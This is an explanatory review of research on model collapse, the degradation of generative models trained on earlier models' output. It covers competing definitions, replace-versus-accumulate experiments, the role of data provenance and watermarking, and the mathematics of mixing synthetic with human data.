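# Model collapse and data provenance: does the source of training data matter more than its volume?

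## What is model collapse, and what does it have to do with where data come from?

Model collapse is the degradation that can follow when developers train generative models (programs that produce text, images or other content) on the output of earlier ones. The term dates from 2023, and a paper in *Nature* in July 2024 made it widely known. It is a concern because developers gather much of their training material from the web, where people publish more and more model output, so new models learn partly from old ones.

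Some researchers now argue that the damage from model collapse depends more on where the data come from than on their amount, which public discussion has mostly focused on. In their view, it matters how far synthetic data (items that a model produced) depart from human data (items that people made, which many papers call real data), and whether the human originals stay available to later models.

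### How a model learns, and how its output comes back

Statisticians treat a collection of examples as draws from an unknown distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible sentence or picture. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, until the model's own distribution is close to the unknown one. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write this goal as p_θ(x) ≈ p_data(x), where x is an item, p_data is the unknown distribution and θ stands for the parameters. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Software generates text by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities.

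A model never matches human data perfectly. Researchers usually measure the mismatch by test loss, the model's average error on human data that it did not train on. The match is worst in the tail of the distribution, which contains uncommon words, facts and styles. The training data include few examples of these, and a sample of the model's output may contain none.

Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, a new model learns from a very large, general collection of data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, report that Meta pretrained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the pretrained model on a smaller set of examples to teach it a task or a style of answering.

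Synthetic data can enter at both stages. Web crawls collect some unintentionally, and Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) note in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* that synthetic data have also turned up in benchmark datasets and in annotations that researchers had paid crowd workers to write. Other synthetic data are produced on purpose. Researchers generate artificial hospital records, for example, because the real ones may be incomplete or closed for privacy reasons. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher" to get a model that is cheaper to run. The student's output may then reach the web and the teacher's next training set.

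Model output also enters training data inside the companies, where developers sample answers from a model and fine-tune the same model or its successor on them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a small case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company traced the habit to a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The habit also grew in responses without that setting. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which the reward favours the tic, the model produces it more often, and developers reuse the output as fine-tuning data. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin". Few researchers would call this collapse, since it began with a reward and a verbal tic is far from a failing model. It is still a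 current example of output returning to a training set, and staff found the cause only after they had linked the responses to the setting that produced them.

### Eight definitions

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process across generations. A generation is one round of training a model, sampling from it and adding the samples to the next model's training data. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tail of the original distribution, where the rare cases are. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to that distribution and often has far less variety.

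Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 publications by hand and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which readers have to infer from the results. They sort the definitions loosely into three families.

| Family | Definition | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss gets worse | Catastrophic rise | Loss rises fast and far; papers often leave "catastrophic" undefined |
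| | Any rise | Loss is at all higher than with human data alone |
| | Unbounded rise | Loss grows without limit over the generations |
| The distribution changes shape | Vanishing variance | Diversity shrinks towards zero and outputs become nearly identical |
| | Lost or blended modes | Whole clusters of human data disappear or run together |
| | Lost tail | The model handles common cases and fails on rare ones |
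| | Invented data | The model produces items that the human distribution does not contain |
| Extra data lose value | Changed scaling law | Additional data improve the model less than the usual relation between data size and loss predicts |

Schaeffer and colleagues list the changed scaling law under the second family as well, so the borders are soft.

A model can collapse by one of these definitions but not by another. Test loss is an average over all human data, so a model could lose a rare dialect while its test loss barely changes. For this reason, Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish test loss from tail risk, the average error on improbable items alone. They think the catastrophic scenarios are avoidable under conditions they consider realistic, but they take the risk of losing rare data seriously.

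*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition of model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) uses two of the eight definitions, unbounded loss and vanishing variance. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds another, based on the distance between the model's parameters after T generations, θ_T, and the true ones, θ*. Under this definition, collapse means that for some fixed distance δ, the probability P(‖θ_T − θ*‖ ≥ δ) goes to 1 as the number of generations, and then the sample size, goes to infinity. Using a probability instead of an average is sensible because a company trains a single sequence of large models, and an average over many hypothetical sequences gives it little guidance about that one.

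### One curve, two verdicts

In 2023 Sina Alemohammad and colleagues named the problem Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease. As *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) recounts, they compared three training loops: one in which each model trains only on its predecessor's output, one that keeps a fixed set of human-made images, and one that adds new human-made images every time. In one experiment, they trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on a fixed set of face photographs and a growing set of synthetic faces. They scored each generation by Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much generated images, as a group, differ from real ones. The distance doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off.

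Alemohammad's team concluded that a fixed stock of human data only delays an inevitable decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same curve that accumulating data had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped growing. Both teams read the curve correctly but defined collapse differently. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, Alemohammad's team counted any rise in error as collapse, while Gerstgrasser's counted only a rise without limit.

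More precise terms would have avoided this disagreement. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes between mitigating degradation and preventing it. Degradation is mitigated if quality levels off below that of the first generation, and prevented if later generations do at least as well as the first. By that standard, the human photographs mitigated the face generator's decline but did not prevent it. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who fear that their models will end up producing nonsense, but of little help to those who have to improve on last year's product.

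### What a provenance record holds

Shumailov and colleagues argue that to sustain learning over a long period, developers need continued access to the original data source and to new data that no language model generated. They add that it is unclear how anyone could track model output at the scale of the web. The missing information is data provenance, the record of where an item came from, who or what made it, when, and how it has changed since.

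Suppose a nurse posts advice on a Portuguese health forum, and another site later runs it through a translation program and republishes it in English. A full record would hold five things:

- the origin, here the forum, along with the site where the crawler found the English copy
- the author, or for synthetic text the generating model and its version
- the dates of writing and of collection
- the transformations, here the translation and any later cleaning, shortening or rephrasing
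- the licence, meaning the terms on which others may copy the text and train on it.

Without the entry for transformations, a curator would have to label the English page as either human-made or machine-made, and either label would be partly wrong. The licence matters because a curator who may not lawfully keep a copy of the original cannot preserve it for the next model.

Labels in research papers can mislead too. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe the starting data in their language experiments as real text, but that dataset, TinyStories, consists of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This doesn't undermine their comparison between keeping the first dataset and discarding it, but readers who take "real" to mean human-written will conclude more from the result than it supports.

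### Two early cases

The problem predates chatbots. By 2011 free translation services had spread machine translations across the web, and researchers were mining the web for matching pages in two languages to train new translation systems. A system trained on machine-translated pages risked relearning its own mistakes. Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues, most of them at Google, searched such mined pages for code left by translation plug-ins (*Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, 2011). In the three worst language pairs in the study, plug-ins had produced 50.6% of the mined content for Tagalog and English, 44.5% for Hindi and English, and 41.9% for Galician and English. These figures cover only the mined pages, not all web pages in each language.

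The team's remedy was a watermark, a statistical signal in the output that its maker can recognise later. For each sentence, the translation system produced 100 candidate translations. A secret function turned each candidate into a string of ones and zeros, and the system favoured candidates with more ones if choosing them lowered quality only slightly. Ordinary text gives about equal numbers of ones and zeros, so a document with a clear surplus of ones probably came from the team's own system, and the team could leave it out of the next training set. In tests on French, the method caught 85% of the watermarked text, wrongly flagged 1.9% of the rest, and lowered translation quality by 0.2 points on BLEU, a standard score. A variant that better survived light editing caught 77%. The holder of the secret function can recognise only its own output, so the method can't detect a rival's translations.

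*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech-recognition model, on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. Many of the transcripts the team found had been produced by other speech-recognition programs. The team wanted to keep Whisper from learning "transcript-ese", and cited earlier evidence that mixing human and machine-made data can significantly impair translation systems. They had no record of how each transcript was made, so they looked for signs of machine output. A transcript all in capitals or all in lower case was very unlikely to be human, and some programs never produced a comma. After training a first model, the team also ranked the data sources by error rate and size, inspected them by hand and removed the poor ones, which caught machine-made captions that the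 earlier rules had missed.

### The argument as three claims

The case for source over volume comes down to three claims, each of which could turn out to be false.

1. The quality gap, meaning how far synthetic data depart from human data, does more harm than the synthetic share, meaning the fraction of the training set that is synthetic. Experimenters can test this by varying one and holding the other fixed.
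2. Keeping human sources, and renewing them, matters more than the total volume of data. The claim fails if enough synthetic data can make up for lost originals.
3. Curators, the people who select and prepare training data, need provenance records to act on either. The claim fails if they can do as well by examining the content alone.

Wu and colleagues have proved something close to this argument for a simplified setting. They represent models as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. A source is stable if it never retrains, such as a supply of human data or a frozen model that learned from human data once. If three models learn only from one another, with no path from any stable source, their errors grow without limit. A fourth model that draws 99% of its data from people and 1% from one of the three also collapses, because 1% of an error that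 grows without limit also grows without limit. But a model can train only on synthetic data and avoid collapse, as long as every model that feeds it, directly or indirectly, traces back to a stable source.

The proofs cover linear regression and a broader class of statistical estimators, and they describe what happens after infinitely many generations. But over five or ten generations, the difference between 1% and 50% may matter a lot.

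"Volume" needs the same care as "collapse", because writers use it for the total amount of data, the synthetic share and the absolute amount of human data. Suppose a curator has 100 billion words of human text. Adding 100 billion synthetic words makes the dataset half synthetic, doubles its total size and keeps all the human text. Replacing half the human text with synthetic text also makes the dataset half synthetic, but the total size stays the same and half the human text is lost.

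Gerstgrasser and colleagues isolated the effect of total volume by training small language models in two loops whose training sets were the same total size at the fourth generation. Test loss was 1.74 in the loop that kept the original stories alongside the synthetic ones, slightly better than the first model's 1.82, and 2.18 in the loop where all the data were synthetic. Total volume cannot explain that difference. The absolute amount of human data does not compete with source as an explanation in the same way, because a curator who keeps and renews human sources also keeps that amount up.

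## How does training on model output degrade a model, and when does keeping the original data stop it?

In the simplest version of the loop, the first model is a list of items with the exact frequency of each. The next model learns its frequencies only from a batch of M items drawn at random from the first. An item with frequency p is missing from the batch with probability (1 − p)^M, because each of the M draws has to miss it. An item with a frequency of one in a million has about a 37% chance of being missing from a batch of one million. If it is missing, the next model gives it a frequency of zero, and no later model can recover it from its predecessor.

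Items that survive the first batch can still disappear later, because each model learns the chance frequencies in the previous model's output. A fact expected to appear once per batch has about an 84% chance of vanishing within ten generations. That chance falls to about 18% with ten expected appearances and close to zero with a hundred. Over a few generations, chance therefore removes single facts and unusual phrasings but has little effect on a topic with thousands of documents.

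If the loop runs long enough, one item fills the whole batch. Shumailov and colleagues prove this with a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one. Chance eventually turns any mixed batch into a batch of identical items, which can then only reproduce itself. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) show in *Lost in Retraining* that an item's chance of being the last one left equals its share of the first batch. Rare items therefore keep the same expected frequency, but most of them disappear while a few become more common by chance.

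Language models generalise, so they can produce sentences that were not in their training data, which slows the loss. But developers often set the sampling software to favour likely tokens, and this adds a bias. Xie and Hu point out that both a low temperature (which concentrates the choice on the most probable tokens) and cut-offs that exclude improbable tokens remove rare events from the output. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models only on their predecessors' stories, test loss rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0.

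### Refitting a bell curve to its own samples

A second example shows what happens to the shape of a distribution. It starts with a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose mean gives its centre and whose variance gives its spread. In each round, we draw n values from the current curve, calculate their mean and variance, and use these to define the next curve.

Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. The logarithm of that factor averages slightly less than zero, about −1/(n − 1), so the typical variance shrinks over many generations. With n = 100, it shrinks by about 1% per generation, and after 100 generations it is e^(−100/99), or roughly 0.36, of the original. About one run in four still has a larger variance than at the start, and in a few runs the variance grows so much that the average over many runs doesn't show the decline. This is one reason *A Probabilistic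 Perspective on Model Collapse* defines collapse by what is likely to happen in a single run.

Meanwhile, the mean drifts. Each generation moves it by a sampling error, and later generations don't correct it. With n = 100, this error is at first typically a tenth of the curve's standard deviation. The expected squared distance from the original mean grows by the same amount each generation, without limit. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance goes to zero and that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original data goes to infinity. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growing distance comes from the drifting mean, and that the vanishing tails contribute almost nothing to it. A rising error is therefore not in itself evidence that a model is losing rare cases.

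The variance shrinks more slowly when each generation uses more samples, as Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*. With a million samples per generation instead of a hundred, 100 generations would reduce the typical variance by only about 0.01%.

Finite sampling is the only source of error in these two examples. Shumailov and colleagues name two more. One is a limited model class. A single bell curve, for example, cannot represent two separate clusters, however much data it is fitted to. On its own, this error does not grow after the first model, since the second model can match the first exactly. The other is imperfect training, in which the training procedure and the chosen objective introduce biases that would remain even with unlimited data. The three errors can compound. A more flexible model may represent the human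 data better, but it may also learn the chance features of one batch more faithfully and pass them on.

### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125M, Meta's 125-million-parameter language model, which was small even in 2024. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured its perplexity, a form of test loss that can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Lower is better. Fine-tuning on the articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34.

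The team then divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block. They fine-tuned the next model on this synthetic dataset, which was as large as the original, and repeated the process with each new model. They ran each experiment five times. When they kept none of the original text, later models still learned part of the task but lost some performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28, or that it rose by 20 to 28 points. The first reading fits better with what Schaeffer and colleagues report from the 2023 version of the work, where perplexity rose, fell again and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

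The degradation is more obvious in the sample texts than in these numbers. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model continued with a garbled paragraph on architecture, and the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models also generated sequences the first model would never have produced. When the team penalised repetition to check whether repeated phrases were causing the degradation, perplexity doubled.

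The team's use of beam search to generate text probably made the loss of variety worse. The search followed the five most probable continuations and returned the best. This excluded much of what the model could have generated, so later models trained on less varied text than random sampling would have produced.

In a second version, the team mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training set and found only minor degradation. They also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping the original data. In comments on the paper, Schaeffer adds that even this version replaces 90% of the data and keeps the dataset the same size.

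The theory in the *Nature* paper covers only the harshest case, in which each model trains entirely on the newest model's output. Its general formula also allows each dataset to include the previous generation's data and the original data, but the proofs set both of those shares to zero. The published article misstated which shares were zero, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected the error in *Author Correction*.

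### Why keeping old data limits the damage

Researchers now distinguish three ways of training successive models on model output. Under "replace", developers discard the old data in each generation and train only on the newest model's output. Under "accumulate", they keep all human and synthetic data and train on all of it. Under "subsample", they also keep everything, but train each model on a random sample of fixed size.

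Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out the difference between replacing and accumulating for linear regression, building on earlier work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues. The task is to learn d coefficients from T examples, each of which contains random noise with variance σ². The first model trains on human data and has an expected test error of

E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

It then labels the same inputs with its own predictions plus fresh noise, and the next model learns from these labels.

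When each model trains only on the previous model's output, the second model starts from the first one's errors and adds a new estimation error of the same expected size. These errors are independent, so their expected squares add up. After n generations the test error is n × E₁, where E₁ is the first model's test error.

Under accumulate, the nth model trains on n batches of equal size, and its coefficients are the average of those it would have learned from each batch alone. Only the newest batch contains new noise, and that batch is 1/n of the data. The noise therefore shifts the coefficients by only 1/n as much as under replace. Test error depends on the square of the shift, so generation n adds E₁/n². The total is

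E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6 × E₁, or about 1.64 times the first model's error.

The theory also covers the story experiment's all-synthetic loop, in which each new synthetic dataset is as large as the accumulated one would have been. At generation n, the noise averages out over n fresh batches, so that generation adds E₁/n to the error. The total error grows without limit, but only as fast as the logarithm of n.

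| Generation | Replace | Replace, with a growing synthetic dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The table gives test error as a multiple of the first model's error. The training sets in the last two columns are the same size, so the whole difference in error between them comes from keeping the earlier batches. By generation 100, human data make up only 1% of the accumulated set.

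Still, training on the original batch alone would give an error of 1, lower than any later value in the table. A hundred batches of human data would reduce the error to about 0.01. In this setting, synthetic data contain no information that the originals lack, so accumulating data limits the harm from synthetic data but doesn't make them useful.

Experiments with neural networks mostly agree, but images are a partial exception. Besides the language models described earlier, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a model that generates molecular structures on 40,000 examples for eight generations. Test loss stayed roughly constant when they accumulated data, but when they replaced it, most of the damage came in the first synthetic generation. They also trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photographs of celebrities' faces. When they replaced the data, the generated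 faces all ended up looking alike. Accumulating data slowed the decline, but test loss kept rising, and later models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses and accessories.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, repeated the comparison in three settings that Shumailov's team had used as evidence of collapse. One was the bell curve. They proved that under accumulate the expected variance approaches

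σ₀² × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n),

where σ₀² is the original variance and n the number of samples per generation. For n = 100 this is about 98% of the original, and the mean typically ends up only about an eighth of a standard deviation from where it started. Kazdan and colleagues also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples from an instruction-following dataset. Test loss rose when they replaced the data and stayed stable when they accumulated it.

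Their third setting was kernel density estimation, which builds a distribution by placing a small bump on each data point. For some datasets, accumulating synthetic data improved the fit to new human data, because the synthetic points filled gaps between the original ones. But with the simplest choice of bump width, test loss can still grow without limit as data accumulates, though very slowly.

### Fixed budgets, and the number of human examples

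Accumulating data also means training on more of it each time, and a developer's computing capacity may not keep up. Kazdan and colleagues tested training on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data in five settings, including language-model pretraining. Test loss was higher than when training on all the accumulated data and lower than when replacing the old data each generation, and it often levelled off. This is a hard test of the value of old data because human examples become scarce in the sample. If the pool grows by one batch per generation, a sample in generation 100 contains on average only 1% as many human examples as the first. Schaeffer and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet proved when the loss levels off in such a loop.

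The same team tried to separate the effect of the number of human examples from the effect of their proportion. They generated 55,000 usable answers with a fine-tuned Gemma 2 model, then fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter version on many mixtures of these answers with 128 to 12,000 human examples. The number of human examples, suitably transformed, accounted for 59% of the variation in test loss, and the proportion for 34%. Both effects were statistically significant.

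With 1,024 human examples or fewer, adding some synthetic data helped, and the best number of synthetic examples was also close to 1,024. With more human examples than that, adding more synthetic data almost always made the model worse. Models trained only on human examples did better than models trained on mixtures with ten times as many human examples. A team with a limited budget may therefore gain more from removing poor synthetic data than from buying more human data.

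The turning point of 1,024 probably does not apply to other tasks. The experiment used one small model, one dataset and a single round of fine-tuning, and the only filter on the synthetic answers was a limit on length. The percentages also depend on the range of mixtures the team tested. But the result is evidence against measuring risk by the synthetic share alone, since a half-synthetic dataset can be better or worse than its human half alone, depending on how large that half is.

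Bertrand and colleagues studied a loop in which the synthetic share stays fixed. Every generation trains on the full set of original human data, plus λ synthetic items from the latest model for each human item. They proved that the loop is stable if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

Here ε is the distance between the human data and the best model of the chosen type, L limits how much the curvature of the training objective differs from one data item to another, and α measures how sharply the objective peaks at the best parameters. Stability means that a model that starts near the best one moves closer to it in each generation. Even with a perfect model class (ε = 0), the condition requires λ < 1/2, so more than two thirds of the data must be human. In that case, with one synthetic item for every four human ones, the remaining error shrinks to a third or less in each generation. A poorer model class has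 a larger ε, so the condition allows fewer synthetic items.

This condition is sufficient for stability, but a loop that does not meet it may also be stable. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, the team's diffusion model (an image generator that removes noise step by step) remained stable with equal amounts of human and synthetic data. On 70,000 photographs of faces, it was stable only with less than one synthetic image for every two photographs. Bertrand and colleagues concluded that a fixed stock of human data can be enough, whereas Alemohammad's team had called for fresh human data in every generation. Schaeffer and colleagues object that each model in the proof starts from its predecessor's parameters, and say they know of no leading model pretrained this way.

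Keeping all the data does not guarantee a good result either. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) analyses maximum likelihood, the usual method of choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable. Under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data avoids collapse even as the human share approaches zero, and the number of samples needed grows only slowly with the number of generations. Without those assumptions, collapse can come arbitrarily fast, even when the original data stay in the training set and the same method works well on human data alone. The counterexamples are artificial, but they show that keeping the original data does not protect every model.

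### How little human data is enough?

In May 2026, news outlets reported that a single human-made data point could prevent model collapse. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* and King's College London's announcement, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism*, both made this claim when describing the study by Jangjoo and colleagues, by then published in *Physical Review Letters*.

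The study concerns exponential families, a class of relatively simple distributions that includes the model of a biased coin. In each generation, the model trains on M of its own samples and m samples from outside. With m = 0 and ordinary maximum likelihood, it collapses. In the examples the team worked out, one outside sample per generation (m = 1) prevents this, however large M is. If developers added an outside sample in only one generation, the model would still collapse.

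Preventing collapse in this sense also does not make a model accurate, because its parameters never settle. In the long run, the probability of any set of parameter values is proportional to e^(−2mD), where m is the number of outside points per generation and D measures how far the model is from the outside distribution. The parameters vary over a range about as wide as the uncertainty of an estimate from 2m observations. With one outside point per generation, a model of a biased coin would therefore vary about as much as people's guesses after two tosses. The process is also slow, because in the team's equations both collapse and protection take a number of generations proportional to M, the number of samples per generation. With a billion samples per generation, a single human example would make no noticeable difference over the first ten generations.

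Regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values, prevented collapse in some of the examples without any outside data. But the penalty then determines the final model, and the human distribution has no effect on it. Scientific Frontline's *Stopping AI Model Collapse and Data Cannibalism* (2026) reports that the team found that outside data had a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large networks have far more parameters than their theory assumes and work under very different conditions.

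Other 2026 work sets a stricter goal and therefore requires more human data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves that models settle within a bounded region if the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold. Xie and Hu's review concludes that mixed loops are safe only if the synthetic share stays below limits that depend on the task. A developer who wants a model to stay close to human data needs to know the limit for their task, which the single-point result does not supply.

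Changing the training method may increase how much synthetic data a model can tolerate. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that reduced the weight of tokens a model already predicts with great confidence. Models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before showing signs of collapse, though the method delays collapse rather than preventing it.

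### Do the alarming results assume too much?

In their ICML 2026 paper, *Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse Distract from Real World Threats*, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the best-known warnings rest on an unrealistic assumption. Most early studies assumed something close to training each new model only on its predecessor's output. In practice, the data already on the internet remains available after a model is trained, so the next model can learn from that too.

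They propose that researchers study pretraining under conditions that resemble current practice, in which computing power and datasets grow, filters improve the quality of the data, and synthetic data accumulate alongside human data while the human share falls. Weighing published results by how well each study meets these conditions, they conclude that test loss will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit. They add that leading companies need no new effort to preserve human data because they already hold large collections from the time when people wrote most of the web.

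The argument is convincing for pretraining on large web collections, where companies don't generally replace all their data. It is weaker for fine-tuning, where a team may well rebuild a small dataset from its latest model's answers. Schaeffer and colleagues limit their case to pretraining and accept that critics may consider other settings more important.

They also estimate how long total collapse would take. In the resampling example, the expected number of generations is roughly D, the number of items drawn each time, multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. Since the stock of public text is about a quadrillion tokens, they conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. The formula overestimates the time for very varied data, though this makes no practical difference when D is so large. Each item in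 a batch is a copy of one in the previous batch, and after about 2D generations on average, all of them descend from a single original item, however varied the first batch was.

But this is an estimate of when the last variety disappears, and losses begin with the first batch. The one-in-a-million fact has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first batch of a million items, even though complete collapse would take up to about two million generations. D is also far smaller in fine-tuning, where a dataset may contain only thousands of examples.

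Schaeffer and colleagues expect that parts of the tail, and some whole clusters of human data, will disappear, but say that nobody knows how many or how fast. They also note that research on replacing and accumulating data deals almost entirely with average test loss. In their 2025 version, it was still an open question whether accumulating data also protects the tail, and the missing glasses in the face experiment are a reason to doubt that it does.

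In reply, *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) argues that model collapse most harms low-resource communities, meaning groups whose languages and cultures have little data online. Training shifts away from the tail of the data, the rare cases in which these groups appear. It also becomes less efficient, which matters most to people with little computing power. The two position papers disagree less about the evidence than about what to emphasise. Schaeffer's team regards talk of collapse as a distraction from the loss of diversity, while Jarvis's team treats that loss as one of the main harms of collapse.

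Keeping the original data also helps only the developers who have it. Shumailov and colleagues expect a first-mover advantage for companies that collected web text before language models were widely used. A new company, or a community starting a dataset in its own language now, has to separate human text from synthetic text.

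## Which does more harm, the amount of synthetic data or its distance from human data?

Web text collected today mixes human and synthetic items, mostly without labels. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) calculated how much such a mixture harms a model, in a setting simple enough for exact formulas. The synthetic share and the quality gap between synthetic and human data appear separately in their result, so their effects can be compared.

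The setting is again linear regression, where each label is a weighted sum of d input numbers plus random noise with variance σ². For example, the inputs might describe a house and the label might be its price. Human and synthetic labels use different weights. In the house example, the model that produces the synthetic labels might give garden size slightly too much weight. The learner fits a single set of weights to all n examples. Its test error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the weighted sums given by the human weights.

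The quality gap, c², is the average squared difference between the labels that the two sets of weights give to the same input, ignoring noise. A gap of zero means that the synthetic labels follow the human rule exactly. The team counts any training data as synthetic if their distribution differs from that of the test data, even if people produced them. House prices that people wrote down twenty years ago would count, for example.

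Statisticians usually split a model's expected error into bias, which comes from a model too simple or too restricted to fit the rule, and variance, which comes from chance noise in the training data. Dohmatob and colleagues proved that training on a mixture adds a third term, ζ:

E = B + V + ζ,

where B is the bias and V the variance. The extra term is zero if there are no synthetic data or if the gap is zero. With ordinary least squares and more examples than inputs, the bias is zero as well. If n is also much larger than d, the error is approximately

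E ≈ σ²d/n + p₂²c²,

where p₂ is the synthetic share. The first term is the variance and the second is ζ.

The second term arises because a model trained on plenty of data learns an average of the two rules. If 10% of the examples are synthetic, the model ends up a tenth of the way from the human rule to the synthetic one. Error depends on the square of that distance, so the second term is 1% of c². Doubling the dataset in the same proportions halves the first term but leaves the second unchanged. The error therefore levels off at p₂²c², a plateau the team calls strong model collapse. In this sense, collapse means that extra data lose their value, not that the model gets worse.

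### A worked example

Suppose σ² = 1, d = 1,000 and n = 100,000, so the first term is 0.01. The table compares training on all the data with training on only the human data. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real dataset.

| Synthetic share | Quality gap c² | Error with all the data | Error with the human data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.011 |
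| 50% | 1 | 0.26 | 0.020 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |

The exact formula changes none of these figures by more than about 5%.

In the first row, discarding 10,000 synthetic examples nearly halves the error, but a curator can do this only with labels of origin. Without them, the curator would need 900,000 examples of the same mixture to reach the error possible with 100,000 labeled examples. No amount of the unlabeled mixture would bring the error below 0.01, while 200,000 labeled examples would bring it to about 0.0056. A curator could therefore, in principle, calculate the value of labels of origin.

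In the last row, discarding the synthetic half is a mistake. It would remove a penalty of 0.0025 but raise the first term by 0.01. Synthetic labels can be this useful because they may pass on information that the curator lacks. A generator trained on 100,000 human examples of this kind should have a gap of about 0.01, and the curator has only 50,000 human examples.

In general, keeping the synthetic data is better if p₁p₂c² is smaller than σ²d/n, where p₁ is the human share. For very small synthetic shares, the exact formula also requires c² to be below σ². At a synthetic share of one half, the gap has to be below 0.04. With ten times as much data, the limit falls to 0.004, so curators with large datasets have more reason to be strict. In Kazdan and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, synthetic answers similarly helped only when there were few human examples.

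In the formula, the penalty is the squared share of synthetic data multiplied by c², the squared distance from human data, so it depends on both the share and the distance but not on total volume. Cutting the share from 50% to 10% divides the penalty by 25, and cutting c² from 1 to 0.01 divides it by 100. Both the share and the distance are squared, so halving either has the same effect. Because the share cannot exceed 1, the penalty cannot exceed c², and a curator who knows that the distance is tiny can ignore the share. The distance has no upper limit, so a small share alone does not guarantee a small penalty.

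### How small a share does harm?

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) stated in the abstract of its first version that as little as 1% synthetic data could lead to collapse. The published version lowers this to 0.1%, which is also the smallest share tested in its experiments. The formula gives a penalty for any share above zero, so neither figure is a threshold. In the worked example, with c² = 1, a 0.1% share adds 0.000001 to the error. The dataset would need a billion examples before the noise term became that small.

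Later summaries tend to omit this qualification. Xie and Hu write in their 2026 review, "Even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce MC [model collapse]." This holds only if the gap is above zero, and a developer will notice the harm only if the dataset is large enough for it to stand out from the noise.

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the proportion of human data is a valid concern but object that accumulating data can keep test loss bounded even as that proportion falls. The two results are compatible, because the error in the formula for mixtures also stays bounded. The harm is that this error stops falling.

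### Tests on neural networks

Dohmatob's team then tested the idea on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, on 2.2 million short stories in simple language, and had it write new stories from the same prompts. They sampled at a temperature of 1 without excluding unlikely tokens, so the settings did not reduce the variety of its output. They trained new models on mixtures containing from 0.1% to 100% synthetic data.

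Even moderate shares of synthetic data slowed the improvement from adding more training data. Dohmatob and colleagues expect the curves to flatten eventually, but saw no plateau in runs of up to about 4 billion tokens. The "real" stories also came from a model, Mixtral-8x7B. Like the TinyStories experiments, this experiment compares a large model's output with a small model's.

An experiment with handwritten digits comes closer to isolating the gap. The team trained networks on 100% synthetic labels and varied the accuracy of the generator from 74.6% to 97.9%. Networks trained on labels from the best generator came close to the best achievable accuracy. With worse generators, accuracy was lower and depended more on network size and the amount of data. This agrees with the formula, in which an all-synthetic dataset does little harm if c² is small.

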